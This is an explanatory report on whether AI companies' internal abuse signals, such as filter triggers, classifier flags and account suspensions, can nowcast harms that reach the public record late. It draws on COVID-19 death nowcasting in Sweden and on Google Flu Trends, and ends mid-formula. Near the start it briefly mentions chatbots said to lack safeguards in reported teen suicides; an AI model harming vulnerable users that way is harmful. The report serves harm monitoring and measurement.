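# Can AI developers' abuse signals predict harms that are reported late?

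## The question and the terms it needs

Harm involving artificial intelligence (AI) systems often enters the public record weeks or months after it happens, and some of it never does. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes one example. Between 2024 and 2026, newspapers reported the suicides of several people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Lawsuits followed, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Any count of these deaths based on press reports or court filings would have come well after the deaths themselves.

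By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot processes every message as it arrives, and its automatic systems may flag some as worrying the same day. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts public databases of AI incidents, which hold only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, with developers, who can collect comprehensive data about their own systems. Could a company's counts of flagged messages this week help estimate harm that will appear in the public record only months from now?

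Statisticians faced a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Deaths took time to reach the official count, so the most recent days always looked better than they were. In *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden*, Bergström, Günther and colleagues (2022) estimated the missing deaths partly from intensive-care admissions two weeks earlier. No published study appears to do the same with an AI company's internal counts. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, McGregor (2026) called for estimating recent AI incidents before the reports are in, and judged this possible "but also super hard".

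### Nowcasts, delays and indicators

A nowcast is an estimate of the present or recent value of a quantity whose records are still incomplete. For example, an analyst makes a nowcast by estimating in early October how many AI incidents happened in September, when only some of September's reports have arrived. A forecast concerns events that have not happened yet, such as incidents in the coming December. Stoner and Economou (2019) make the same distinction in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*.

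The target series is the slow record that the nowcast estimates, such as deaths per day in the Swedish case or AI incidents per month. The reporting delay is the time between an event and its entry in that record. A fraud committed on 3 September and entered in a database on 20 November has a reporting delay of 78 days. For AI incidents, the delay ranges from days to months, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

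The simplest nowcasts use only past delays. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four cases have been reported so far for the latest date. Past delays suggest that 40% of a date's cases are reported this quickly, so the estimated final total is 4 / 0.40 = 10. In general, the nowcast is *z* / *F*, where *z* is the number of reports so far and *F* is the share of the eventual reports that normally arrive by this point.

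This method's estimates are unstable for the newest dates, where *F* is small. If only 5% of reports normally arrive this soon, one extra or missing report changes the estimate by 20. When reports take months to arrive, the estimate stays this unstable for months.

A leading indicator, a faster series whose movements tend to come before those of the target series, can help here. Economists use new factory orders this way because orders come before production. To turn an indicator into an estimate, the analyst needs a conversion ratio, the number of recorded harms that follow per unit of the indicator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that about two recorded frauds have followed every 1,000 warnings from an automatic system. The analyst would then estimate about 12 frauds for a month with 6,000 warnings, even if no reports have come in yet. A full statistical model combines this estimate with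 the partial count and gives the partial count more weight as reports accumulate.

One more quantity belongs in the picture. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur; Mengesha and colleagues define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For self-driving cars the usual measure is miles driven, and for a chatbot it might be users, conversations or messages. Exposure matters because a rising count of incidents has several possible explanations. Both Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues separate the factors that a raw count mixes together, which one can write as a product:

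recorded harms = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that enter the record

If the count doubles, the system may have become more dangerous, it may have twice as many users, or journalists may have become interested. A nowcast estimates the count but does not by itself show which of these factors changed.

### Harm recorded late and harm never recorded

A record can be missing both harm that will be recorded late and never-reported harm, meaning harm that no record will ever contain. On any given day, these two gaps look the same. For example, one victim of an AI-assisted fraud will go to the police next month, while another will never realise that a machine wrote the messages, or will be too embarrassed to tell anyone.

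Both gaps also occur in epidemiology. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* points out that a COVID-19 death may never be counted if nobody tested the patient and the death certificate does not name the disease. With AI, the second gap, harms that are never reported, is probably large. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) lists as a limitation that incident databases depend on media coverage and so miss unreported incidents. Mengesha and colleagues likewise argue that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms, and that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events in the English-language press compared with slow or diffuse ones.

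A nowcast fills only the first gap, because only that gap eventually closes. By the following spring, an analyst can see what share of September's incidents had been reported by early October, and use that share to estimate totals for later months. The same check isn't possible for harms that are never reported. If eight reports are in and 40% normally arrive by now, the nowcast is 20. But an analyst can't tell from the record whether those 20 recorded harms are a fifth of 100 real ones or half of 40.

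Stoner and Economou state this formally. Let *x* be the true number of cases, *y* the number that will eventually be recorded, and *π* the probability that any one case is recorded, so that *y* follows a binomial distribution with *x* trials and probability *π*. Many cases with a low *π* can produce the same *y* as few cases with a high *π*, so telling them apart requires outside information, such as an independent estimate of the overall reporting rate.

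A leading indicator does not correct for harms missing from the record, because the analyst calculates the conversion ratio from recorded harms. A model fitted to deaths reported in newspapers, for example, estimates how many more deaths newspapers will report. A low nowcast is therefore weak evidence of safety. Abraham and colleagues give the same warning about periods in which a database holds no incidents of a given type, which they treat as "absence of evidence" rather than "evidence of absence".

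### What an AI company can count

A developer-side signal is any count an AI company can take from its own systems. Four kinds matter here, and they differ in what triggers them.

A filter trigger is an event in which an automatic rule or model blocks or interrupts a request or an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes an example. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) detects a violation while the model is answering, the answer stops, and the programmer's software receives a refusal code that can include a policy category such as "cyber". The guide distinguishes this from a refusal that the model itself writes, which arrives as ordinary text. A count of filter triggers therefore leaves out many cases where a model declined to help.

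A classifier flag is a mark that an automatic system puts on a message or account as possibly harmful, whether or not the system blocks anything. Flags are provisional. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who assess flagged conversations and accounts in context and may dismiss a flag as low risk.

A developer suspends an account by closing it temporarily or permanently, and a permanent suspension is called a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists warnings as well as suspension and termination.

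Usage counts, such as the number of users or messages, are the simplest of the four. They measure exposure and involve no judgement about anyone's conduct. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates usage data from data on impacts and incidents, which is sensible because most chatbot use harms nobody.

These counts appear at different times. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of automatic detection. Filters and fast classifiers screen requests and answers as they pass through. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine the flagged interactions, and other monitors check accumulated logs at intervals. A filter therefore triggers during the conversation, while a suspension may come well after it.

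None of the four is a count of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a scale that begins with a hazard, a dangerous condition in a system. The hazard becomes a situation when the system interacts with the outside world. Next comes a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and finally the harm event. A blocked request for a phishing email is at most a near miss, and a novelist's question about poisons may set off a similar filter without being a near miss. Conversely, Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, and that discovery then depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

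### The argument in five premises

The comparison with intensive care is an analogy that needs testing before anyone relies on it. In the hospital, the indicator and the target are physically linked. Bergström and colleagues rely on the order of the disease's stages, from infection through hospital and intensive care to death, which means that new entries at one stage carry information about the next. No comparable sequence connects a flagged message to a recorded fraud. The sender may give up or switch to another company's model, and a recorded fraud may have begun in a conversation that no filter flagged.

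For the analogy to hold, five things must be true.

1. The harm eventually enters a countable record. Some months later, somebody must be able to say how many harms of a given kind took place in a given period, under a definition that has not shifted in the meantime. Without that, there is nothing to fit a model to and no outcome against which to check it. The record need not be complete, but if the share of harms that enter it changes, the nowcast will follow the reporting and not the harm.

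2. The signal measures activity from which the harm arises. Two series can rise together merely because both grow with the number of users. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has published leading indicators for national economies for decades, does not accept a statistical association on its own: Gyomai and Guidetti (2012), in *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, require an economic justification for the relationship as well. The equivalent for AI would be an account of how conversations of the flagged type lead to harms of the recorded type.

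3. The signal comes early enough, and by a fairly steady interval. What counts is the lead over the record, which need not be a lead over the harm. A flag from the very day of a fraud is still useful if the fraud takes three months to reach a database. A suspension that the company imposes after reading about the case in a newspaper is not. The interval must also be regular enough for the analyst to know which month's flags to match with which month's incidents. For its own indicators the OECD aims at an average lead of six to nine months with relatively little variation.

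4. The conversion ratio is stable, or analysts can re-estimate it quickly. A company might install a more sensitive classifier that flags twice as many messages from the same users, and each flag would then correspond to half as many frauds as before. A lasting change of this kind in the relation between two series is a structural break. Re-estimating the ratio takes recorded harms from after the break, and those arrive only with the usual reporting delay. If that delay is four months, the analyst spends roughly four months with a ratio that may be wrong by a factor of two.

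5. Responses to the signal do not undo the relation. Companies collect flags in order to act on them. If a company bans the flagged accounts and the bans prevent frauds, a surge in flags may come before a fall in recorded harm. A response that never changes does little damage, because its effect is already part of the past conversion ratio. (Doctors, too, act on intensive-care admissions, by treating the patients.) The danger comes from responses that grow stronger or weaker, above all when they do so because the signal has moved.

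Even if all five hold, the signal may still be of no practical use. The analyst already has the partial count and the history of past delays, so the signal must improve on an estimate made from those alone. Johnson and colleagues argue that without a consistent baseline, researchers may struggle to tell how much a more elaborate method helps. Bergström and colleagues made such a comparison, testing their models with leading indicators against one that had none.

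To test a signal, an analyst chooses a past date, removes everything that became known later, and makes two nowcasts, one with the signal and one without. The analyst then compares both with the total that eventually emerged, and repeats this for many dates. How much a signal can improve the nowcast depends on the reporting delay. If most reports arrive within days, the partial count alone soon gives a good estimate. An early signal could add much more when reports take many months, but the analyst then has fewer months with complete counts from which to learn how useful the signal is.

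## How ICU admissions were used to estimate COVID-19 deaths in Sweden

Bergström and colleagues, four statisticians at Stockholm University, ran this kind of comparison on seven months of Swedish COVID-19 deaths. Using data on admissions to intensive-care units (ICUs) to adjust an estimate that started from the previous day's deaths helped a little, but replacing that starting point with the ICU data made the estimates worse.

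### How a death reached the record

*Evaluating Nowcasting Methods for COVID-19 Related Fatalities in Sweden* (Lindroos, 2021) describes how deaths were reported. A physician sent a death certificate to the Swedish Tax Agency by the next business day, and the Tax Agency informed the Public Health Agency. If the person had tested positive for the virus in the 30 days before death, the Public Health Agency counted the death as a COVID-19 death, whatever its cause. The Public Health Agency listed deaths by the day they happened and added late reports to earlier days.

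This rule needed little judgement, which helped keep the count consistent. A second authority, the National Board of Health and Welfare, instead counted deaths by the cause listed on the death certificate. It counted more deaths than the Public Health Agency in the spring of 2020, when tests were scarce, and fewer later.

Even officials who knew about the reporting delays underestimated them. At a press conference on 8 May 2020, the Public Health Agency ended its trend line at 28 April to allow for them. The line showed 69 deaths for that day, but the number later rose to 83. *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay* (Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin, 2023) reports that deaths at the peak of the first wave at first seemed to level off at around 60 a day, but the complete count, more than two weeks later, was close to 120.

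### The reporting triangle

The Public Health Agency did not publish when each death was reported, but Altmejd and colleagues saved its daily publications, and comparing them shows how long reports took. The agency's total for deaths that occurred on 15 April 2020 was 6 on the day itself, 41 a day later and 45 the day after that. So 6 deaths were reported the same day, 35 after one day and 4 after two.

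Statisticians write *n*(*t*, *d*) for the number of deaths that happened on day *t* and entered the published count *d* days later. The table arranges four days of Lindroos's data by *t* and *d*, as they stood on 17 April 2020.

| Day of death | Delay 0 days | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 5 | 26 | 18 | 11 | 60 |
| 15 April | 6 | 35 | 4 | ? | 45 |
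| 16 April | 10 | 28 | ? | ? | 38 |
| 17 April | 4 | ? | ? | ? | 4 |

The known counts form a triangle, so this arrangement is called a reporting triangle. The question marks stand for reports still to come, which a nowcast estimates. Without these estimates, deaths appear to fall from 60 to 4 in three days, mainly because there has been less time for deaths on the later days to be reported.

Long before epidemiologists faced this problem, insurers had to set money aside for accidents that had happened but for which no claim had arrived. They traditionally use the chain-ladder method, which estimates how much the total grows with each further period of waiting. In the table, the three days with at least two publications had 21 deaths in total when first published and 110 a day later, a growth factor of 5.2. The next two factors, calculated the same way, are 1.3 and 1.2. Multiplying the 4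 deaths known for 17 April by all three factors gives an estimate of about 33 deaths for that day reported by 20 April. The estimate is fragile, because with 5 early reports instead of 4 it would have been about 42.

Epidemiologists were using related methods to estimate AIDS cases by 1986, according to Lindroos. Several health agencies now use nowcasts, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Dutch public health institute. But Johnson and colleagues report that most agencies that could use them still either show uncorrected data or leave out the most recent days. The arithmetic isn't specific to disease, so the same triangle could be filled with AI incidents, using months instead of days.

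Multiplying by the chain-ladder factors is the same as dividing by the share of deaths that is normally reported by this point. If 6 deaths have been reported and the share is 20%, the estimate is 6 / 0.20 = 30 deaths, 24 of which have not yet been reported. A share of 20% is realistic for Sweden, where Altmejd and colleagues found that, on average, 7% of deaths were reported in the first two days of reporting and 15% of the remainder in the next two, or about 21% after four days. In the United Kingdom, 25% were reported in the first two days.

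### A model for deaths and a model for delays

A low early count can mean that few people died or that reports are slow. Bergström and colleagues therefore model the two separately and then multiply them. Each count in the triangle follows this distribution:

*n*(*t*, *d*) ~ NegBin(mean = *λ*(*t*) · *p*(*t*, *d*), dispersion = *φ*)

Here *λ*(*t*) is the expected total number of deaths on day *t*, and *p*(*t*, *d*) is the probability that a death on that day is counted exactly *d* days later. If the expected total is 30 and the probability of a two-day delay is 10%, the expected number of deaths counted exactly two days later is 3.

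NegBin stands for the negative binomial distribution, which describes counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The Poisson, the simplest distribution for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. In Lindroos's version of the negative binomial, the variance is *μ* + *μ*² / *φ*, where *μ* is the mean. If *μ* and *φ* are both 6, the variance is 12, compared with 6 for the Poisson. The extra variance makes the nowcast react less strongly to a single high or low count.

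The statisticians model reporting delays using the chance that a death enters the count on a given day if it has not done so already. Suppose this conditional probability is 20% on the day of death and 50% on each of the next two days. Then 20% of deaths enter the count on the day they occur, 40% the next day (half of the remaining 80%), and 20% the day after (half of the remaining 40%). The probability can differ by weekday, and it is zero on days without a publication, which at the time of the study were Saturdays, Sundays, Mondays and public holidays.

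The chance of a death being reported can also change over time, along a trend whose slope may change every two weeks. Altmejd and colleagues found that about 30% of deaths on 2 April 2020 were reported within two working days, compared with only about 10% of deaths on 18 May. An analyst who still assumed 30% for 18 May would have estimated about a third of the true total.

Most of this structure comes from *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020), which estimated how many people had recently fallen ill. The method is Bayesian, which means that the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow it. A computer then draws many possible versions of the missing part of the triangle. Adding each version to the deaths already reported gives a possible total for each day, and the spread of these totals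 shows how uncertain the nowcast is.

### Three ways to estimate expected deaths

The three models in the Swedish study use the same delay model and differ only in how they describe *λ*(*t*), the expected number of deaths. All three use its logarithm, so a rise from 10 to 11 expected deaths counts the same as a rise from 100 to 110, because both are 10% increases.

Model R is a random walk, in which each day starts from the level of the day before and moves up or down by a random amount:

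log *λ*(*t*) ~ Normal(log *λ*(*t* − 1), *σ*²)

The parameter *σ* controls how much deaths tend to change from one day to the next. Model R uses only the death reports. Few reports are in for the newest days, so for those days the model mostly extends the recent level, with growing uncertainty. It can therefore show a turning point only after the death reports have begun to show it.

Model L replaces the previous day's level with the leading indicator:

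log *λ*(*t*) ~ Normal(*β*₀ + *β* · *M*(*t*), *σ*²)

In the main version, *M*(*t*) is the number of ICU admissions 14 days earlier, averaged over seven days to remove the effect of weekdays. The analyst estimates *β*₀ and *β* from past data. With the invented values *β*₀ = 2.5 and *β* = 0.045, 20 admissions a day give log *λ* = 3.4, or about 30 expected deaths, and 25 admissions give about 37 or 38. The coefficient *β* acts like a conversion ratio, except that each additional admission multiplies expected deaths by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number. Model L still uses the partial death count through the reporting triangle, but it does not link one day's deaths to the next.

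Model RL combines the two:

log *λ*(*t*) ~ Normal(log *λ*(*t* − 1) + *β* · *M*(*t*), *σ*²)

Here *M*(*t*) is the change in ICU admissions between two consecutive weeks, again lagged by 14 days. RL starts from the previous day's deaths and adjusts that level up or down using the ICU data. If *β* is zero, RL is identical to R.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose expected deaths were 30 yesterday, average ICU admissions had risen from 20 to 25 a day, and *β* is 0.004. The logarithm of expected deaths then rises by 0.004 × 5 = 0.02, so expected deaths rise to 30 × e^0.02, or about 30.6. Seven days of growth at this rate would raise expected deaths from 30 to 34.5. The model also includes a random movement. With *σ* = 0.1, the 95% range for today's expected deaths, before any reports arrive, is about 25 to 37.

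If 9 deaths have been reported for today, when 20% normally would have been, dividing 9 by 20% gives 45. A rough calculation that ignores the extra variation and the neighbouring days raises expected deaths only from 30.6 to 31.6, because nine reports are weak evidence. Adding the 9 reported deaths to the 80% of 31.6 not yet reported gives a nowcast of about 34. Once 36 deaths have been reported, when 80% normally would have been, the same calculation gives about 43, close to the 45 from dividing 36 by 80%.

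### The test

Bergström and colleagues tested the models on the 117 days between 20 October 2020 and 21 May 2021 on which the Public Health Agency published new figures. For each day, they scored only the estimates for the latest seven days, because these are the most informative about the current trend.

The statisticians chose the 14-day lag before the test began because it fitted best between April and 19 October 2020. A lag chosen on the test period would have made the indicator look better than it could have been in practice. ICU admissions were also reported late, but only 3.4% took longer than 14 days, so they did not correct for the delay. They did nowcast ICU admissions on their public web page, *COVID-19 Nowcasting* (Bergström, Günther and colleagues, 2023), using reported cases as the indicator. They set a maximum reporting delay of 35 days for deaths, and only 1.3% took longer.

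During the test period, Sweden recorded 8,656 deaths and 4,734 ICU admissions. Even if every ICU patient had died, around 3,900 people, or 45% of the dead, would have died without entering intensive care. Altmejd and colleagues note that Swedish deaths came from two groups, hospital patients and people in elderly care, whose deaths followed different trends and were reported at different speeds. ICU admissions were therefore useful for estimating deaths partly because some ICU patients later died, and partly because admissions reflected how widely the virus was spreading among people who might die of it.

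To compare the nowcasts, the team mainly used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It measures how far a probabilistic estimate lies from the outcome, and lower is better. Let *x* be the final number of deaths and *P*(*i*) the probability that the nowcast gives to a total of *i* or fewer. Then:

CRPS = Σ (*P*(*i*) − 1[*x* ≤ *i*])², summed over *i* = 0, 1, 2, …

The term 1[*x* ≤ *i*] equals 1 if *x* is no larger than *i*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 30 people died. A nowcast that gives 34 with certainty scores 4, the size of the error. One that gives equal chances to 28, 30 and 32 scores 0.44. One that gives equal chances to 20, 30 and 40 scores 2.22, because the estimate, though also centred on 30, is vaguer. The score also penalises false certainty, so equal chances for 24, 34 and 44 score 3.56, slightly better than a certain 34.

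The log score depends only on the probability that the nowcast gave to the exact outcome, and a lower score is again better. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far off the central estimate was, giving large errors more weight and leaving out the stated uncertainty. Coverage is the share of a model's intervals that contain the final number. If the stated uncertainty is right, this share is about 95% for 95% intervals.

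| Measure | R (no indicator) | L (ICU level) | RL (random walk with ICU change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 6.53 | 7.04 | **6.28** |
| Log score | **3.62** | 3.85 | 3.63 |
| RMSE | 9.18 | 9.95 | **9.09** |
| Coverage of 75% intervals | 76.9% | 66.2% | 75.0% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 91.8% | 81.0% | 89.9% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95.9% | 88.5% | 95.0% |

### What the ICU data added

Adding the change in ICU admissions lowered the CRPS by 3.9% and the RMSE by 1.0%. The CRPS fell by 0.25, or a quarter of a death per day, over a period when Sweden averaged about 40 deaths a day. The log score did not improve. The models scored 3.62 and 3.63, which both mean that they typically gave a probability of about 2.7% to the exact number of deaths.

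Part of the gain was in precision. In the nowcasts of 30 December 2020, which the paper shows in detail, R and RL had similar central estimates and both models' intervals contained the final number of deaths for every day, but RL's intervals were narrower. The models differed most for the newest days and became more alike as reports came in.

The gain is modest partly because the baseline was already good. In a comparison covering 17 dates in February and early March 2021, Lindroos had found that a model of the same type as R did better on almost every measure than the method behind a widely cited Swedish website. The 117 test days also provide less evidence than 117 independent days would, because they come from one country and a single winter and spring, and nowcasts made on successive days share most of their data.

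On average, model L did worse than R on all three scores, and its 95% intervals missed the final number 11.5% of the time, more than twice as often as they should have. But until the end of 2020, L did better than the other two models, with lower scores and fewer large errors. The three were similar in January, and L was clearly the worst from February to April. As long as the relation between ICU admissions and deaths held, ICU admissions gave a better starting point than the previous day's deaths.

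Reported cases did not improve the estimates of deaths, either alone or combined with ICU admissions. Cases preceded deaths by 18 days, compared with 14 for ICU admissions, but there were about 110 cases per death, and the number of cases depended on how many people got tested. Bergström and colleagues do not establish why cases did not help, but they mention that deaths depend less on testing policy. This suggests one reason may be that testing changes can alter the case count even when the epidemic stays the same.

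Later studies of other diseases and countries give mixed support. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared eight models from independent teams. The teams submitted their nowcasts daily, before anyone knew the outcome, which is a harder test than the Swedish one. The only model that also used case counts had the best average score. But it also allowed for delays of up to 84 days, while most of the others stopped at about 40 and underestimated the late reports, so the comparison cannot show how much of its success came from the case counts.

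In England, adding an indicator made estimates less accurate. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An application of nowcasting methods*, estimated recent cases of norovirus, a stomach infection, during the winter of 2023/24. One of their models predicted the latest week from earlier weeks. When they added counts of symptoms that people had entered into an online health-advice service, the model's error score, which resembles the CRPS, rose from 4.57 to 10.28. Two models that used partial reports without any indicator scored 3.03 and 2.29. Mellor and colleagues suggest that the symptoms may have been too unspecific or may not have come before the cases. The version with symptoms also used a longer stretch of past data, which may also have contributed to the difference. The study did not test an indicator together with partial reports, the combination that had worked in Sweden.

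### The vaccination break

In early January 2021, model RL underestimated deaths. ICU admissions had fallen quickly, so the model estimated a steep fall in deaths, but deaths fell more slowly. RL was accurate again by mid-January, after about two weeks.

Bergström and colleagues think vaccination, which began in Sweden on 27 December 2020, was the likely cause. This explanation fits the first days of January poorly, because with a 14-day lag, the estimate for 5 January rests on ICU admissions around 22 December, before vaccination began. The Christmas holidays may have contributed, since the Public Health Agency skipped several publication days and Altmejd and colleagues note that delays grow longer during holidays. In the nowcasts of 30 December, none of the three models fully captured how the longest delays were changing.

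Vaccination better explains why model L overestimated deaths for about two months from February. If vaccines first protected old people in care homes, many of whom would otherwise have died without reaching intensive care, deaths would have fallen while ICU admissions continued to reflect the epidemic among younger patients. The fall in deaths per ICU admission was a structural break, even though ICU admissions still measured the same thing.

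Such changes were common during the pandemic. Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, cites estimates that 3.6% of known cases were fatal with the original virus, 2.0% with Delta and 0.7% with Omicron. He also shows that the most common way of tracking such a rate is biased when the rate is changing. This method divides today's deaths by the number of cases or admissions a fixed number of days earlier.

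Suppose, for example, that 100 people a day enter hospital, and that half of those who die do so after 7 days and half after 21. Overnight, a new treatment cuts the death rate for new patients from 40% to 20%. Ten days later, 30 people die, 20 of them admitted before the change and 10 after it. Dividing these 30 deaths by the 100 admissions of 14 days earlier gives 30%, although the rate for new patients is already 20%. The ratio doesn't fall to 20% until 21 days after the change. Even with perfect records, an analyst can't see the full effect of a sudden change until the slower outcomes arrive.

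### Why the model recovered so quickly

Bergström and colleagues attribute the recovery to refitting the model on every reporting day, which let *β* adjust as new deaths came in. But they refitted model L in the same way and it remained wrong for months, so refitting alone cannot have been enough.

Unlike model L, model RL starts from the previous day's deaths. In model L, the ICU data determine the level of expected deaths, so if the relation between the two changes, every new estimate is too high or too low until the coefficients adjust. They adjust slowly because the same *β*₀ and *β* must also fit the days before the change. In model RL, a wrong coefficient affects only the step from one day to the next, and reported deaths keep correcting the level. If the ICU data stop being informative, *β* can shrink towards zero, which leaves model R.

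That correction depends on deaths being reported quickly. Almost 99% of Swedish deaths were recorded within 35 days, many of them much sooner. Two weeks after the break, the statisticians could already see that deaths were not falling as fast as ICU admissions had suggested. Other countries were slower, and *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) found that in Brazil it took ten weeks for 90% of deaths to appear. With delays like that, the same error would have lasted longer.

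The large number of deaths also made it possible to distinguish a change in the ratio from chance quickly. At an average of 40 a day, there were about 560 deaths in two weeks. The relative random error of a count of *n* independent events is roughly 1/√*n*, which is about 4% for 560 deaths. With 10 events in the same period, the error would be about 32%, and an analyst could easily mistake a real change in the ratio for chance, or chance for a real change.

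Finally, the model could not adjust to changes in the lag between ICU admission and death, because the statisticians re-estimated *β* every day but kept the lag at 14 days. If better treatment had kept dying patients alive for an extra week, the model would have matched deaths with admissions from the wrong week. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge that the lag is unknown at the start of a pandemic and may change during it. They suggest estimating it together with the rest of the model.

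## What makes an early signal reliable: lessons from disease surveillance

Doctors admit patients to intensive care only when they judge the illness to be serious, whereas an AI company's counts would reflect what people type into a commercial product, whatever their reason. A closer precedent is Google Flu Trends, which Google ran from 2008 to 2015 to estimate influenza in the United States from searches. It tracked flu well at first, then missed the start of a pandemic and later overestimated flu for two years.

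### How Google chose the search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) aimed to use searches to estimate the same share within about a day. They considered time lags between searches and visits but did not use them, so the searches could indicate current flu levels before the CDC published them but did not forecast later illness.

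The team counted weekly searches in each state for each of the 50 million most common queries. They divided each count by total searches in that state so that growth in overall searching would not affect the results. Next they tested how well each query alone reproduced the CDC's figures in nine regions. They then added up the best queries and found that the top 45 combined gave the most accurate estimates for weeks not used to fit the model. All 45 concerned flu, related illnesses or remedies. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to flu, including some about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", made the estimates much worse.

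The final model was:

logit(*P*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · logit(*Q*) + *ε*

Here *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that match the 45 queries, *ε* is random error, and logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*). When *x* is small, logit(*x*) is close to the natural logarithm of *x*, so if *β*₁ were 1, doubling the share of searches would roughly double the estimated share of visits. Google's model, like model L in Sweden, set the expected level from the indicator alone, but it also left out all recent official figures.

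Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the model to 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in nine regions, and tested it on 42 later weeks, where its average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97. But the data it was fitted to covered only four winters, which all nine regions had at the same time. With 50 million candidate queries, many would match four winters of flu by chance or because they were seasonal. Matching accidents of past data that will not recur is called overfitting. The test period contained another ordinary winter, so it could not distinguish queries that follow flu from those that follow the season.

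Ginsberg and colleagues did foresee other failures, warning that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert.

### The missed wave of 2009

In spring 2009, a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread outside the usual season. Flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits in the CDC's data but at 1.5% in Google's estimates (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). Google's estimates of illness above the normal level for the time of year were 30 to 40 times too low.

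In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC (2011) found that 48% of the search volume in the original model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or the symptoms of those complications. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches for a given level of flu than they had before, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the CDC's figures. Data from ordinary winters could hardly have revealed this difference, because searches about complications had risen along with flu in those winters.

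In September 2009, Google introduced a new model that used about 160 queries instead of about 40. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model, but Google had fitted the new model to that wave. The second wave, in autumn, was a fairer test, and the new model's typical error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one. Refitting improved the estimates, but too late for the first wave, when an early warning would have been most useful.

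### The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

At the peak of the winter of 2012/13, Google Flu Trends estimated that 10.6% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 6.1%. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) shows that the overestimation had started earlier. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, including by about 65% in the first week of 2012.

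The high correlation between Google's and the CDC's estimates hid these errors because correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. An estimate that is always double the truth still has a correlation of 1 with it. In 2012/13 the national correlation was about 0.95, although Google's estimate of illness above the seasonal level was 2.7 times the CDC's. Olson and colleagues found a similar correlation for the wave that Google had missed in 2009. The much lower correlation from Cook and colleagues leaves out two weeks of intense media attention, so the result also depended heavily on the choice of weeks.

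Google's engineers blamed the overestimates on news coverage, which they thought had led worried people to search. Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. They think the flu probably got no more coverage in 2012/13 than during the bird flu scare of 2005/06 or the 2009 pandemic, and news coverage does not explain the large errors of 2011/12. They attribute the errors at least partly to changes in Google's search service and to the engineers' decision to leave past CDC reports and the time of year out of the model.

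Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Someone with a cough might then search for flu treatments, which would raise the number of flu-related searches even if no more people were ill. The timing fits the overestimates but does not prove that these changes caused them. Olson and colleagues note that the errors were hard to explain because Google did not disclose the search terms it used for its estimates.

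Google revised the model again in 2013 to dampen the effect of media coverage. The following winter, its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with an average error of 0.211 percentage points. A simple model that used only the time of year and CDC figures at least two weeks old had an average error of 0.233. The difference could have been due to chance, so current search data gave Google little or no advantage over older official data.

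Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.085. Lazer and colleagues' combined model also used Google's errors from two and three weeks earlier, which let it correct a persistent overestimate. Because the national improvement was based on about 30 weeks of data, it could have been chance, but the improvement across ten regions was statistically significant.

### What past official data added

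Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, developed this combination further. Their model, ARGO, has the form:

*y*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *α*ⱼ · *y*(*t* − *j*) + Σ *β*ᵢ · *X*ᵢ(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

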